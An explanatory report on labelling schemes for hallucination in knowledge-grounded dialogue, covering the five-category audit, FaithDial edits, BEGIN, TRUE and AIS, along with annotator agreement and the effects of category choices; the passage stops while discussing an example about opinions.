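# How people label hallucination and entailment in dialogue responses: categories, annotator agreement and cost

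## Background: dialogue responses that should rely on a given text

Knowledge-grounded dialogue is a natural language processing task in which a system continues a conversation using information from a given text. This text, called the knowledge snippet, can be a single Wikipedia sentence or a few hundred words of film synopsis, news and trivia. The systems write fluently, but their replies often contain information that the snippet does not support, which researchers call hallucination. To measure how often this happens and to test automatic detectors, researchers have people compare each reply with its snippet and label it, mainly by whether the snippet supports all, part or none of the reply.

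Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, define the task formally. At turn n, the system receives the dialogue history H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁), which is the earlier utterances in order, and a body of knowledge K = (k₁, …, kⱼ). Its response must meet two separate requirements. It must be coherent with H, and some non-empty part of K must support it. Prabhumoye, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Focused Attention Improves Document-Grounded Generation*, say that the history sets the background and the document provides the content. In their example, a model given only the history might produce "Yes, I agree", which is empty, or "Yes, and the Times published it on the front page", which fits the conversation but has no basis in the document.

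Unlike in question answering, the other speaker may not have asked a question. A greeting or a remark about the weather allows many good replies, so an evaluator cannot simply compare the system's output with one correct answer. The evaluator also cannot rely on the gold response, which a human speaker wrote in the original dataset, because it may contain information the snippet does not support.

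Current systems that retrieve documents before answering face the same task. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a competition track in which systems receive a dialogue history and reference passages and must base the final turn strictly on the passages.

### One exchange and three replies

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) reports a human audit of three dialogue datasets and the output of models trained on them. In one short example, the given text is a single sentence defining cinematography as the science or art of motion-picture photography, which records light electronically with an image sensor or chemically on film stock. The other speaker says hello and asks what the system thinks about cinematography, and three models reply.

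GPT2 is a general-purpose language model that generates text one token at a time. For the audit, it was fine-tuned on the snippet and the history joined into a single input. Its reply described being in school for cinematography and "doing the art of photography for over 15 years now", and the published label for this reply is hallucination.

DoHA, a model by Prabhumoye and colleagues, adds a separate attention mechanism for the document to a pretrained model called BART, to process the snippet separately from the dialogue history. It produced the response "I do enjoy the science and art of motion-picture photography", which is a partial hallucination because the description of cinematography comes from the snippet but the speaker's enjoyment of it does not.

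The audit's version of CTRL is GPT2 with control tokens, markers placed before the input to steer the model towards less subjective and better supported replies. Its reply opened with "You're right", repeated the definition almost word for word and ended with "What about you?" This reply counts as entailed, which means that the snippet fully supports it. It is also rather odd, because the other speaker hadn't asserted anything. The audit's labels include one for replies that are supported by the snippet but don't work well as conversation.

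Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021) introduced the control tokens in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*. During training, the tokens record three properties of each gold response: whether it uses the first person, how many of its words also occur in the snippet, and whether a classifier labels it as supported by the snippet. When the model generates a reply, its operators set all three to the desired values. In BEGIN, the benchmark that Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues introduced, CTRL refers to a version built on a different model, T5.

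### Hallucination as lack of support

Under the audit's definition, a response is hallucinated if a reader cannot fully verify it from the snippet, "even if it is true in the real world". In everyday use, a chatbot that hallucinates makes things up, and what it makes up is usually false. In one of the audit's examples, about the film *The Social Network*, the snippet describes how Mark Zuckerberg built a website for rating fellow students. The human speaker replies that Justin Timberlake is in the film, which is true but unsupported because the snippet doesn't mention him. BEGIN contains a reply that is both unsupported and false. Given a snippet on the five boroughs of New York City, GPT2 produced a sentence about "over 46,000 large metropolitan areas" and called New York the most populous state. Only the lack of support matters for the label.

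Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two notions into formulas. Let a be an answer, R the reference text and c any single claim in a. Write R ⊨ c when R gives sufficient evidence for c, R ⊭ c when it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c when it contradicts c. Then:

- Under *reference faithfulness*, a is a hallucination if it contains some c with R ⊭ c.
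- Under *factual correctness*, a is a hallucination if it contains some c with R ⊨ ¬c, or some c that is specific, checkable and untrue.

The criteria give the same result when an answer contradicts the reference or adds a false detail. They differ when a correct answer adds something true that the reference lacks, as in the Timberlake case. Valjakka and colleagues study question answering with very short reference answers, where penalizing true additions is a mistake. They do not extend this criticism to tasks in which a system should work from supplied evidence.

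The stricter criterion is practical for grounded dialogue because an annotator can usually apply it by reading the conversation and the snippet, without doing outside research. But the procedure does not check whether the snippet itself is accurate. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) explicitly treats the source as the reference and leaves its quality to a separate evaluation. A false response can therefore meet the criterion. In *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018), a sample document for the film *Inception* gives the year as 2009, and a worker tells their partner that the film came out that year. It came out in 2010.

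Unsupported content is untrue more often in some kinds of text than in others. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which distort information in the source document, from extrinsic ones, which add information that a reader could not infer from it. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in its news summaries were untrue. That figure is not a good guide to conversation, where much of the unsupported material is opinion or personal experience that nobody could look up.

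### Entailment

Textual entailment is the relation between a snippet and a response it supports. Researchers also call such a response "attributable" or "faithful"; this report uses "entailed". *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces the classic definition: a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Here, the text is the snippet and the hypothesis is the response. An entailed response may leave out most of the snippet, but it can't contain even one unsupported clause. The definition also allows common knowledge, for instance that a company has a chief executive.

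*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of dialogues that workers edited to remove hallucinations, uses a stricter definition. A response is faithful if it follows logically from some non-empty part of the knowledge, meaning that no interpretation makes that part true and the response false. Annotators can hardly apply this literally. They can judge something closer to the older definition, but its "typically" and "most likely" leave room for interpretation, which leads to some of their disagreements.

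Conversation adds a difficulty because replies are often fragments with no definite meaning on their own. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues imagine a user who asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies that he was 25. The annotator first has to expand this into the full statement that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* appeared, then judge whether the statement would be true with "according to" and the source in front of it. It would be if the source gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, though the annotator has to subtract to see this. In a harder example from the same paper, the source gives the running times of three films and the reply gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is easy, but the annotator must already know that these three films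 make up the trilogy, and annotators differ in what they know.

### Three datasets of human conversation

Most of the labelling work concerns three English datasets. For each, researchers paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave one or both of them text to read.

| Dataset | Conversations | Subject | Knowledge snippet | Average snippet length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
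| Wizard of Wikipedia | 22,311 | 1,365 topics | A Wikipedia sentence | About 27 words |
| CMU-DoG | 4,112 | 30 films | A section of a document about the film | About 215 words |
| TopicalChat | About 11,000 | 8 broad topics | Wikipedia extracts, Reddit facts, news text | About 270 to 300 words |

In *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), a "wizard" with access to Wikipedia talks to a curious "apprentice" without it. Before each reply, the wizard sees passages retrieved by a search system, which together average about 61 sentences according to *Low-Resource Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2020). The wizard clicks the sentence most relevant to the intended reply or chooses "no sentence used". The audit dropped turns marked "no sentence used" because they have no source sentence to check the reply against.

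The instructions told wizards not to parrot the sentence and to make the knowledge fun and engaging, and they did. In one dialogue that Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues reprint, an apprentice who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The snippet defines surfing, and the wizard answers, "I absolutely love to surf". That may well have been true of the worker, but a model trained on the exchange learns to produce the same sentence even though it cannot surf. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues found first-person language in 44% of the wizard responses in the training data, and attributed it to people's ordinary habit of embellishing.

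CMU-DoG (short for CMU Document Grounded Conversations) is a dataset of conversations about films by Zhou and colleagues. Each film has a document in four sections, one with basic facts and reviews and three with scenes from the plot, and a new section appears as the conversation proceeds. In 2,128 conversations, only one of the two workers sees the document and tries to persuade the other to watch the film or avoid it. In the remaining 1,984, both see it, and the instructions ask them to imagine they have just watched the film and to show whether they like it. The document cannot contain a worker's own opinion of the film, so a worker who followed this instruction would have written responses that annotators later had to label as hallucination.

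The speakers in TopicalChat have no fixed roles. *Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023; first appeared in 2019) describes reading sets drawn from Wikipedia introductions, *Washington Post* articles and fun facts from Reddit. Partners sometimes receive the same set and sometimes different ones. After writing each message, workers marked where its content came from, and they could choose "Personal Knowledge", so the design allowed for content from outside the reading.

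In all three cases the collectors wanted lively conversation between people, and they got it. The later audits evaluate how well those conversations would serve as a model for systems that should stay within a source. That is a fair thing to evaluate, but it doesn't show whether the workers did the job they were given.

Longer snippets are harder to label, because an annotator can take in 27 words at a glance but has to search through 300. Dziri, Milton and colleagues restricted their large crowdsourced round to Wizard of Wikipedia for this reason. Newer benchmarks use even longer texts. The one behind the SemEval task has 110 conversations and 842 tasks, and *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that the task's organisers cut the documents into passages of 512 tokens, or word pieces, with several passages available for a single reply. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination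 Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering benchmark whose contexts average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000. They warn that even vigilant annotators can miss a subtle hallucination in such material.

### What the labels are for

Researchers use human labels to estimate how often hallucination occurs and to test automatic metrics. The 2022 audit made such estimates for both a dataset and model output. More recently, *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) sampled 400 real conversations between people and language models and used human annotators to label all 800 query-response pairs, to avoid noise or bias from automatic methods. BEGIN collects human labels for about 12,000 model responses so that researchers can test whether a metric scores supported responses above unsupported ones.

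People are hard to replace for this second purpose because a metric cannot be used to validate itself, and a second metric may share its faults. When the purpose is to estimate a rate, any systematic error in an automatic labeller biases the estimate, and a larger sample does not remove that bias. Chen and colleagues call human-verified labels the gold standard, though costly and slow, and describe labels from language models as a practical but noisy alternative.

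Valjakka and colleagues compared human labels on 900 answers with the results of word-overlap scores, an entailment classifier and seven language models used as judges. All of these methods agreed with the main human annotator substantially less than a second human did. This was partly because the humans had labelled factual correctness, while the judges were first asked whether the reference supported the answer. Most of the judges agreed more closely with the humans once the prompt asked about factual correctness instead. An automatic labeller can thus apply the wrong definition of hallucination consistently across a whole dataset, and the mistake is hard to notice without human labels to compare against.

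## The five labels and the questions that assign them

The 2022 audit places every response in one of five categories: entailed, full hallucination, partial hallucination, generic or uncooperative. Dziri, Milton and colleagues adapted the categories from BEGIN and from AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources), an evaluation procedure that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues devised. Crowd workers answered a few questions about each response, and the combination of answers determined its category.

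### The five definitions

The audit illustrates each category with an exchange from Wizard of Wikipedia.

An *entailed* response contains only information that the snippet supports. In the example, the apprentice finds dragons fascinating and wonders where they originated. The snippet doesn't answer the question, but it describes a dragon as a legendary creature that features in the myths of many cultures. The wizard replies, "I'm not sure, but I know that it is a legendary creature", and then mentions the myths. This response is labeled entailed even though the snippet contains nothing about what the wizard knows, so an admission of ignorance evidently doesn't count as unsupported information.

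A *full hallucination* contains unsupported information and nothing that the snippet supports. The audit's general definition of hallucination, a response that a reader cannot fully verify, is looser and would also cover mixed responses. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues more explicitly describe full hallucinations as responses with no faithful content. In the audit's example, the snippet explains that time-travel stories often involve changing history. The wizard stays on that topic but uses nothing from the snippet, naming *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* as a "favorite version of time travel" and praising its logic.

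A *partial hallucination* mixes supported and unsupported content. In one example, the apprentice remarks that romance can be small acts, like making breakfast, although people portray it as unattainable grand gestures. The wizard answers, "I agree it has been portrayed as impossible actions," and then adds the snippet's point that love covers a variety of emotional and mental states. The first part of the answer repeats what the apprentice has just said, but it counts as hallucination because only the snippet is admissible as evidence, not the conversation. The label applies whatever the proportion of unsupported content, so one invented clause in an otherwise accurate paragraph is enough.

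A *generic* response, such as "Sounds good", is vague and conveys no factual information. In a less obvious example from the audit, the apprentice has heard of the band Van Halen, and the wizard asks, "Are you a fan of hard rock?" The wizard's snippet dates hard rock to the mid-1960s, but the question neither uses the snippet nor makes any claim beyond it.

An *uncooperative* response is fully supported by the snippet but doesn't work as a reply in the conversation. In the example, the apprentice can't find a job, is thinking of going back to school to become a counsellor, and asks what the wizard does. The wizard answers by lightly rewording the snippet, which defines marketing as a way to create, keep and satisfy customers.

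The boundary between uncooperative and entailed is not sharp. In an exchange about the film *Mean Girls*, one speaker says that Rachel McAdams had an even better role as Regina George. CTRL, the model trained with control tokens, replies "I see" and then gives the film's genre, director and year. This reply ignores the remark about as much as the marketing reply ignores the question, but its published label is entailed. The definition doesn't make clear which label applies. Perhaps the "I see" was enough, or perhaps a remark needs less of a reply than a direct question.

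### The questions in order

Workers saw the snippet, under the heading "Evidence", together with the conversation and the wizard's response. The questions form a tree with the five labels at its ends:

```
1. Does the response contain information the snippet does not support?
│
├─ YES ─ 1a. What type of information is it?  (does not affect the label)
│        1b. Does the response also contain supported information?
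│            ├─ NO ───── FULL HALLUCINATION
│            └─ YES ──── PARTIAL HALLUCINATION
│
└─ NO ── 2. Is the response faithful to the snippet, or generic?
             ├─ GENERIC ── GENERIC
             └─ FAITHFUL ─ 3. Is it cooperative with the other speaker?
                              ├─ YES ── ENTAILED
                              └─ NO ─── UNCOOPERATIVE
```

A note beside the first question warned workers that a response could be on the same topic as the evidence and still use extra information, as the time-travel reply does. For question 1a, workers chose among six types of unsupported content: a personal experience, an opinion, feelings, unsupported facts, advice, and an acknowledgement that uses information from the other speaker. The last type covers replies like the one about romance.

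Annotators use questions 1, 1b and 2 together to establish whether the response contains supported information, unsupported information, both or neither. A response with only unsupported information is a full hallucination, one with both kinds is a partial hallucination, and one with neither is generic. Annotators answer the question about cooperation only if the response contains supported information and no unsupported information.

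The wizard's questions can be generic or faithful. In a screenshot of the interface, the snippet lists motives for vegetarianism, such as health, politics and the environment, and the wizard asks whether the other speaker became a vegetarian for one of these reasons. Unlike the question about hard rock, this one takes its content from the snippet, so a worker could reasonably label it faithful.

### Two replies about surfing

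The surfing exchange from FaithDial shows how the tree works and where it is hard to apply. The seeker (FaithDial's name for the apprentice) asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard says they love it, calls riding on the forward face of a wave exhilarating, and asks whether there are many sharks nearby.

The answer to question 1 is yes, because the snippet contains nothing about this speaker's love of surfing or about exhilaration. For question 1a, a worker could reasonably choose personal experience or feelings. The answer to 1b is also yes, because the forward face of a moving wave comes directly from the snippet. The response is therefore a partial hallucination, which matches the published label. The worker never reaches the question about cooperation, although this wizard did answer the seeker's question.

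The wizard's next turn is harder to label. According to the new snippet, waves suitable for surfing occur mainly in the ocean but also in lakes and rivers. The wizard mentions "a little hidden cove near me" with great waves, then adds that suitable waves are found mainly in the Pacific Ocean. The cove is clearly unsupported. The second claim is close to the snippet, but the word "Pacific" changes its meaning. The published label is hallucination rather than partial hallucination, so the annotator apparently did not count the part about the ocean as supported. Someone who split the claim into "in the ocean" and "in the Pacific" could answer yes to question 1b and choose partial hallucination instead. The tree sets the order of the questions, but it doesn't specify how finely a worker should divide a sentence before answering them.

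### Cooperation, and why the question comes last

The third question relies on an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that speakers in a conversation normally recognize some common purpose and expect each contribution to serve it. Grice derived four groups of maxims from this cooperative principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* summarizes them, Quantity requires as much information as the exchange needs and no more, Quality requires an attempt at truth, Relation requires relevance and Manner requires clarity.

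Listeners rely on these expectations to make sense of indirect replies. In one of Grice's examples, a speaker who is low on gas hears that there is a station around the corner, assumes the reply is relevant, and infers that the station is probably open. A charitable apprentice could treat the marketing reply the same way and infer that the wizard works in marketing. But the reply would still not address the apprentice's trouble finding work, and the snippet would not support the inference.

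Grice's full set of maxims would make hallucination a kind of uncooperativeness. The fuller list in christianlehmann.eu's *Cooperative principle* includes, under Quality, "do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence", and every hallucinated response breaks that rule if the snippet is the only evidence. The audit instead gives hallucination two labels of its own and uses "uncooperative" only for responses that the snippet supports but that fail in some other way, usually by being irrelevant. Dziri, Milton and colleagues found that most of the models' uncooperative responses copied large pieces of the snippet without adapting them to the conversation.

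The marketing reply adds nothing to its snippet, so it is as well supported as the dragon reply. This is why "uncooperative" is a subdivision of "entailed", and why the audit adds the two categories together to get an overall entailment rate. A model can score very well on that rate by reciting its snippet whatever the other speaker says.

The written definition describes an uncooperative response as possibly "purposefully misleading" or as showing an unwillingness to cooperate, but an annotator cannot observe a purpose in GPT2's output. The audit's task description gives a more practical test, which is whether the response is coherent with the conversation history. FaithDial's version of the question adds that the wizard should not ignore a question or be otherwise unhelpful.

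Sometimes no response can be both fully informative and fully supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the maxims of Quantity and Quality can conflict when a speaker lacks the evidence for an adequate answer. The wizard with the marketing snippet had this problem, because a sentence about marketing cannot support any answer to "What do you do?" An honest answer about the worker's job would have been cooperative but still counted as a hallucination. A speaker can avoid the conflict, as in the dragon reply, by admitting they don't know and then offering information from the snippet.

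Workers answer the question about cooperation last, and only for responses they have already judged faithful. If the marketing reply had also invented a date for the first advertising agency, it would have been labeled partial hallucination, and the label would not have shown that the reply ignored the apprentice. The share of responses labeled uncooperative is therefore smaller than the share that fail the conversation, because it includes only responses whose content is supported.

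This matters when comparing speakers who hallucinate at different rates. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the audit's annotators marked 3.6% of GPT2's responses as uncooperative, against 8.5% of the human ones. GPT2's rate was lower because fewer of its responses qualified for the label. Only 15.3% of them were entailed in the broad sense that includes uncooperative responses, against 32.7% of the human ones. Within those groups, the uncooperative shares are about 24% for GPT2 and 26% for humans. Each figure comes from a sample of about 200 responses, so the groups are small and the two shares are practically indistinguishable.

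### A second layer: what kind of utterance is it?

The five labels do not distinguish an invented fact from an opinion, so the audit also gives each response one or more labels from a system called Verbal Response Modes (VRM). *Describing Talk* (Stiles, 1992) presents VRM as a way of coding what a speaker does with an utterance. VRM grew out of a classification of psychotherapists' responses to clients, and researchers have since applied it to conversations in medicine, courtrooms and families.

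VRM classifies an utterance by three questions: whose experience is the topic, whether the speaker has to presume to know the other person's experience, and whether the viewpoint is the speaker's own or a shared one. "Experience" here includes knowledge, so a fact the speaker reports counts as the speaker's experience. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight modes. The audit uses six, leaving out Interpretation, in which a speaker explains or judges the other's experience, and Reflection, in which a speaker puts the other's experience into words from the other's point of view.

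| Type | What the utterance does | Whose experience | Presumes to know the other's? | Viewpoint | Example in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveals opinions, feelings or personal experience | Speaker's | No | Speaker's | "I think science fiction is an amazing genre" |
| Edification | States something objective | Speaker's | No | Shared | "Recycling includes items like metal and plastic" |
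| Advisement | Guides the other's behaviour | Speaker's | Yes | Speaker's | "You should be patient and persistent to succeed" |
| Confirmation | Agrees, disagrees or shares an idea | Speaker's | Yes | Shared | "I agree that love encompasses a variety of different emotional and mental states" |
| Question | Requests information or guidance | Other's | No | Speaker's | "What is your favorite song?" |
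| Acknowledgement | Shows only that the message has arrived | Other's | No | Shared | "Mmm. OK" |

The distinction between Disclosure and Edification matters most for hallucination. The two types differ only in viewpoint, but Stiles points out that an Edification succeeds by being true, whereas a Disclosure succeeds by being sincere. Other people can check an Edification, but nobody can demonstrate that a Disclosure matches a state of the world. A researcher could look for another source for an unsupported Edification and perhaps find that the claim is correct, but no reference work could confirm a Disclosure such as a wizard's statement that they find surfing exhilarating.

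The audit defines Disclosure more broadly than Stiles does. In *Describing Talk*, information counts as Disclosure only if it is private in principle, however personal it may be. A patient who says they have been in hospital all week is reporting something that others could observe, so Stiles codes the intent as Edification. The audit includes personal experience without this restriction, so GPT2's line about doing photography for over 15 years fits the category, even though it would be a checkable statement if a person made it. The category therefore contains some claims that are factual in form, along with opinions and feelings.

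With that caveat, the second layer shows more precisely what went wrong. In the sampled human responses from Wizard of Wikipedia, 50.9% of the hallucinations were Disclosure, which involves a speaker's own views or life. The models differed in how often they hallucinated and in what way. GPT2 and DoHA hallucinated mostly through Disclosure, while CTRL, whose training discouraged first-person pronouns, did so mostly through Edification. A developer couldn't tell from the five labels alone that CTRL's remaining errors were more often unsupported facts.

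The two layers are independent, so a Disclosure is not automatically a hallucination. The dragon reply has the VRM label Disclosure, presumably for "I'm not sure, but I know", and is still entailed. A response can also have several VRM labels. The time-travel reply, for example, is labeled both Edification and Disclosure.

Other researchers have used the second layer to filter data. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a collection of tests for search and related tasks, includes a version of Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues' dataset in which a system must find the passage that belongs to a conversation. This version keeps only responses labeled Edification, on the grounds that their source passages are unambiguous.

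### FaithDial: from labelling to editing

For FaithDial, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues turned the audit's questions into instructions for repairing responses. Crowd workers classified wizard responses from Wizard of Wikipedia and then rewrote those that failed. FaithDial also made the wizard a bot that may rely only on the given knowledge, while the seeker is a human who may talk about anything, including personal matters. The wizard should phrase the knowledge conversationally, and when the knowledge contains no answer, it should admit this and keep the conversation going.

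Each label led to a different edit:

- For a full or partial hallucination, the worker removed the unsupported information and replaced it with supported information.
- For a generic response, the worker added content from the snippet.
- For an uncooperative response, the worker made it fit the conversation while keeping it faithful.
- An entailed and cooperative response stayed as it was, apart from small corrections of grammar and spelling.

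Workers had to paraphrase the snippet, and automatic checks stopped them from copying segments of it. Otherwise, the easiest way to repair a hallucination would have been to paste in the snippet, which is how CTRL produced so many uncooperative responses.

FaithDial also changed the questions. In the audit, workers judged directly whether a response without hallucination was faithful or generic. FaithDial's workers instead answered whether it contained supported opinions or feelings and whether it contained supported facts, and a response with two negative answers counted as generic. FaithDial added a question about whether something the seeker said had prompted the unsupported information.

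In the edited surfing exchange, the wizard says it cannot surf because it is a virtual bot, sympathizes about the sharks and paraphrases the definition of a surfer. The seeker's next turn originally asked where the wizard liked to surf. That no longer made sense, so the worker changed it to a question about waves outside the ocean, which the following snippet happens to answer. Workers sometimes edited the seeker's turns in this way to keep a conversation coherent. Across the dataset's 5,649 dialogues, they changed 84.7% of wizard responses and 28.1% of seeker turns.

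A linguist examined 400 responses from 45 edited dialogues and found that 48% of the conversations contained something the wizard could not answer from the snippets. Half of the fallback replies followed objective questions about the topic, 30% followed personal questions and 20% followed opinions. The conflict between informing and staying within the evidence therefore arose with objective questions as well as personal ones.

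FaithDial's formal definition of faithfulness covers only part of what the editors did. Let uₙ be the utterance at turn n and Kₙ the knowledge available at that turn. Then:

uₙ is faithful if and only if there is some Γₙ ⊆ Kₙ, with Γₙ ≠ ∅, such that Γₙ ⊨ uₙ.

Here Γₙ is a selection of one or more facts from the knowledge, and ⊨ means logical consequence, whereas in the formulas by Valjakka and colleagues it means "sufficient evidence". In classical logic, anything that follows from part of the knowledge also follows from all of it, so Γₙ identifies the supporting facts without changing which utterances are faithful.

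The condition doesn't include the conversation history, so the marketing reply is faithful whatever the apprentice asked, and cooperation needs a separate question. The definition also doesn't apply to a plain question or a "Sounds good", because neither is true or false. And it excludes some of the edits that FaithDial recommends, since a definition of surfing doesn't imply that the wizard is a bot or that it is sorry about the sharks. Yet Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues label a similar reply faithful, in which a model explains that as a bot it can't be a paramedic and then describes what paramedics do. In practice, then, annotators judge what the response conveys about the topic and make exceptions for sympathy, admissions of ignorance and the bot's statements about itself.

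That working rule is hard to reconstruct from some cases in the released data. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues store the labels as lists, and their sample entry has both "Hallucination" and "Entailment", which seems to represent a partial hallucination. The original reply gives the correct start and end months of a concert tour and then asks, "Can you imagine being on the road that long?" Only this question could be the unsupported part. Yet the question about hard rock, which is no closer to its snippet, counted as generic.

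*CHARP* (2024) introduced a diagnostic set that tests whether models can reason over the conversation history while staying within the snippet. It found a strong correlation between training on FaithDial's edited conversations and failure to use the history. The formal definition alone cannot explain this failure, since the editing rules required workers to make each reply fit the conversation. *CHARP* examines annotation artifacts as a cause and recommends adding training examples that require both reasoning over context and faithfulness to the snippet.

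## Other ways to draw the categories and choose the unit

The audit's five labels combine ideas from BEGIN and AIS, but neither scheme divides responses in quite the same way. BEGIN's categories changed between versions. Later researchers have disagreed about whether an opinion can be a hallucination, and about whether to label a reply, a sentence or a whole conversation. These choices can change the measured hallucination rate for the same responses.

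### How many categories

The first version of the BEGIN benchmark adapted its categories from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) looked for recurring errors in 200 GPT2 responses. They kept the entailment and contradiction labels and split neutral into hallucination, off-topic and generic.

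| Label | Example | Share of development set |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The snippet and the reply both describe Bob Ross as an American painter and television host | 33.6% |
| Hallucination | The snippet gives the size of Tucson's television market; the reply says the city "was largely influenced by the television culture" | 32.2% |
| Generic | "It seems you might like skiing in the winter" | 27.5% |
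| Off-topic | The snippet is about Toyota's hybrid cars; the reply is about the development of rayon | 6.1% |
| Contradiction | The snippet says most law schools offer only a three-year programme; the reply says ten years | 0.6% |

Annotators also scored how cooperative each response was, but this score did not affect the label.

The categories overlap. In a conversation about bees, "They have pretty big personalities" is both off-topic and generic. According to the annotators, 78% of the generic responses and 71% of the off-topic ones may also contain hallucinated information. Dziri and colleagues gave the generic and off-topic labels precedence over hallucination, so the 32.2% in the table excludes these responses. Including them would raise the share of responses with hallucinated information to as much as 58%. In the 2022 audit, workers looked for unsupported information first, and a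 response that contained any could not be generic, so "generic" covers different responses in the two schemes.

The 0.6% figure for contradictions is also hard to interpret. Annotators gave scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted into labels by checking each label in a fixed order and stopping at the first that applied. They checked for hallucination, which included any response that the snippet did not fully support, before contradiction. Since a response that contradicts its snippet is not fully supported by it, this order, taken literally, would label most contradictions as hallucinations. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the models rarely contradicted their snippets.

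Annotators also found the finer distinctions harder to apply. Dziri and colleagues estimated human accuracy by comparing each annotator's label with the majority label on responses that three annotators had labelled. Accuracy was about 75% with all five labels and 90% with the three neutral categories (hallucination, off-topic and generic) merged. Some drop is inevitable with more labels to choose from, and all of the additional errors here were confusions among those three categories.

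The final version of BEGIN has three labels: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. A pilot study tried to separate hallucinations, contradictions and off-topic responses, but the boundaries were hard to define and annotate, so BEGIN merged all three into "not attributable".

*TRUE* (2022) uses only two labels, consistent and inconsistent, across 11 datasets from summarization, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing. The reasons it gives are mostly practical. Most of the existing datasets had no finer labels, binary labels allow comparison across tasks, and they are enough for a developer who wants to filter out unfaithful text. *TRUE* also draws a comparison with machine translation, where researchers adopted fine-grained error labels only after years of progress had made coarse ones insufficient, and it places grounded text generation at an earlier stage. That judgement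 was about the models of 2022, and by the same reasoning better models would call for finer labels.

Converting existing labels to two categories can misclassify responses. *TRUE* counts BEGIN's entailed responses as consistent and all others, including generic ones, as inconsistent. But the paper defines a text as consistent if all the factual information it conveys agrees with the source. A generic response conveys no factual information, so it should count as consistent.

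The main reason to keep "partial hallucination" as a separate label is that researchers can merge it with "full" later, but they can't recover the distinction from a yes-or-no label. The distinction also helps them find faults, since a model that produces mostly full hallucinations isn't using its snippet, while one that produces mostly partial hallucinations is using the snippet but adding unsupported details. However, annotators must also judge whether any part of the response is supported, and the answer can depend on how finely they divide a sentence, as the surfing reply about waves in the Pacific showed.

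### What counts as supported

AIS also ends in a yes-or-no judgement, but Rashkin and colleagues define more precisely what an annotator should judge. Let s be a sentence in a context c, which consists of the earlier conversation and the time t. Let P be the parts of a source that the system supplies as evidence. The *explicature* E(c, s) is a paraphrase that has the same truth conditions as s but makes sense without the conversation. The sentence is attributable if and only if:

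1. The system provides P along with s.
2. The meaning of s in c is clear enough for an explicature to exist.
3. The explicature is a *standalone proposition*, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know the time.
4. A generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, E(c, s)".

In the earlier example about George Harrison's age, the reply "He was 25 years old" fails the third condition. Replacing the pronoun with the name isn't enough, because "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't specify when. The explicature also has to mention the release of *Wonderwall Music*. The definition includes time because the truth of a standalone proposition can depend on when it is said. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" only became true in late 2016.

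The third condition excludes questions. "Have you heard that album?" has a clear explicature but makes no claim. Rashkin and colleagues left such cases to future work, suggesting that annotators might ignore the questions in a response or judge what the questions presuppose. In the 2022 audit, annotators had to label every question, which led to the doubtful boundary between generic and faithful questions.

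Annotators don't need to know these definitions. In the first stage, which covers interpretability, they see the conversation and the response but not the source, and say whether they can understand all the information in the response. If they can, they then see the source and say whether it fully supports that information. The instructions tell them to apply the "according to" test strictly, so a response that changes a slight detail or omits important context is not fully attributable.

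The interface hides the source at first because annotators are too forgiving when they can see it. People normally try to make sense of what someone says, and they do the same for a machine. Suppose the system had answered the question about Harrison's age with "it was 25". The pronoun is wrong and the number could refer to several things, so Rashkin and colleagues count this reply as uninterpretable. An annotator who could see Harrison's date of birth could work out the intended meaning and credit the system with a clear statement it never made. In their experiments, hiding the source was crucial to getting strict judgements of interpretability.

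Having two stages also means that the reported attribution percentage covers only the responses judged interpretable. For one model, a small version of T5 that had not been fine-tuned for the task, annotators judged responses on 200 examples from QReCC, a dataset of conversational questions and answers. They found 43.0% of the responses interpretable and 82.6% of those attributable, so about 36% of all the responses passed both stages. The audit's entailment rate is a share of all responses, so a reader has to multiply the two AIS percentages before comparing them with it.

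AIS has no label for uncooperative responses because it leaves relevance and similar qualities to separate evaluations. The reply that recited a definition of marketing to someone looking for work would pass under AIS.

### Opinions and personal remarks

The schemes differ most over statements that no source could support. One response from FaithDial illustrates the differences. According to the snippet, Facebook announced React Fiber, a new core algorithm for its React software library, on April 18, 2017. The wizard replies, "I did a little dabbing myself in web dev, it's really fun!" In a second sentence, the wizard reports the announcement and suggests that the other speaker look at React Fiber.

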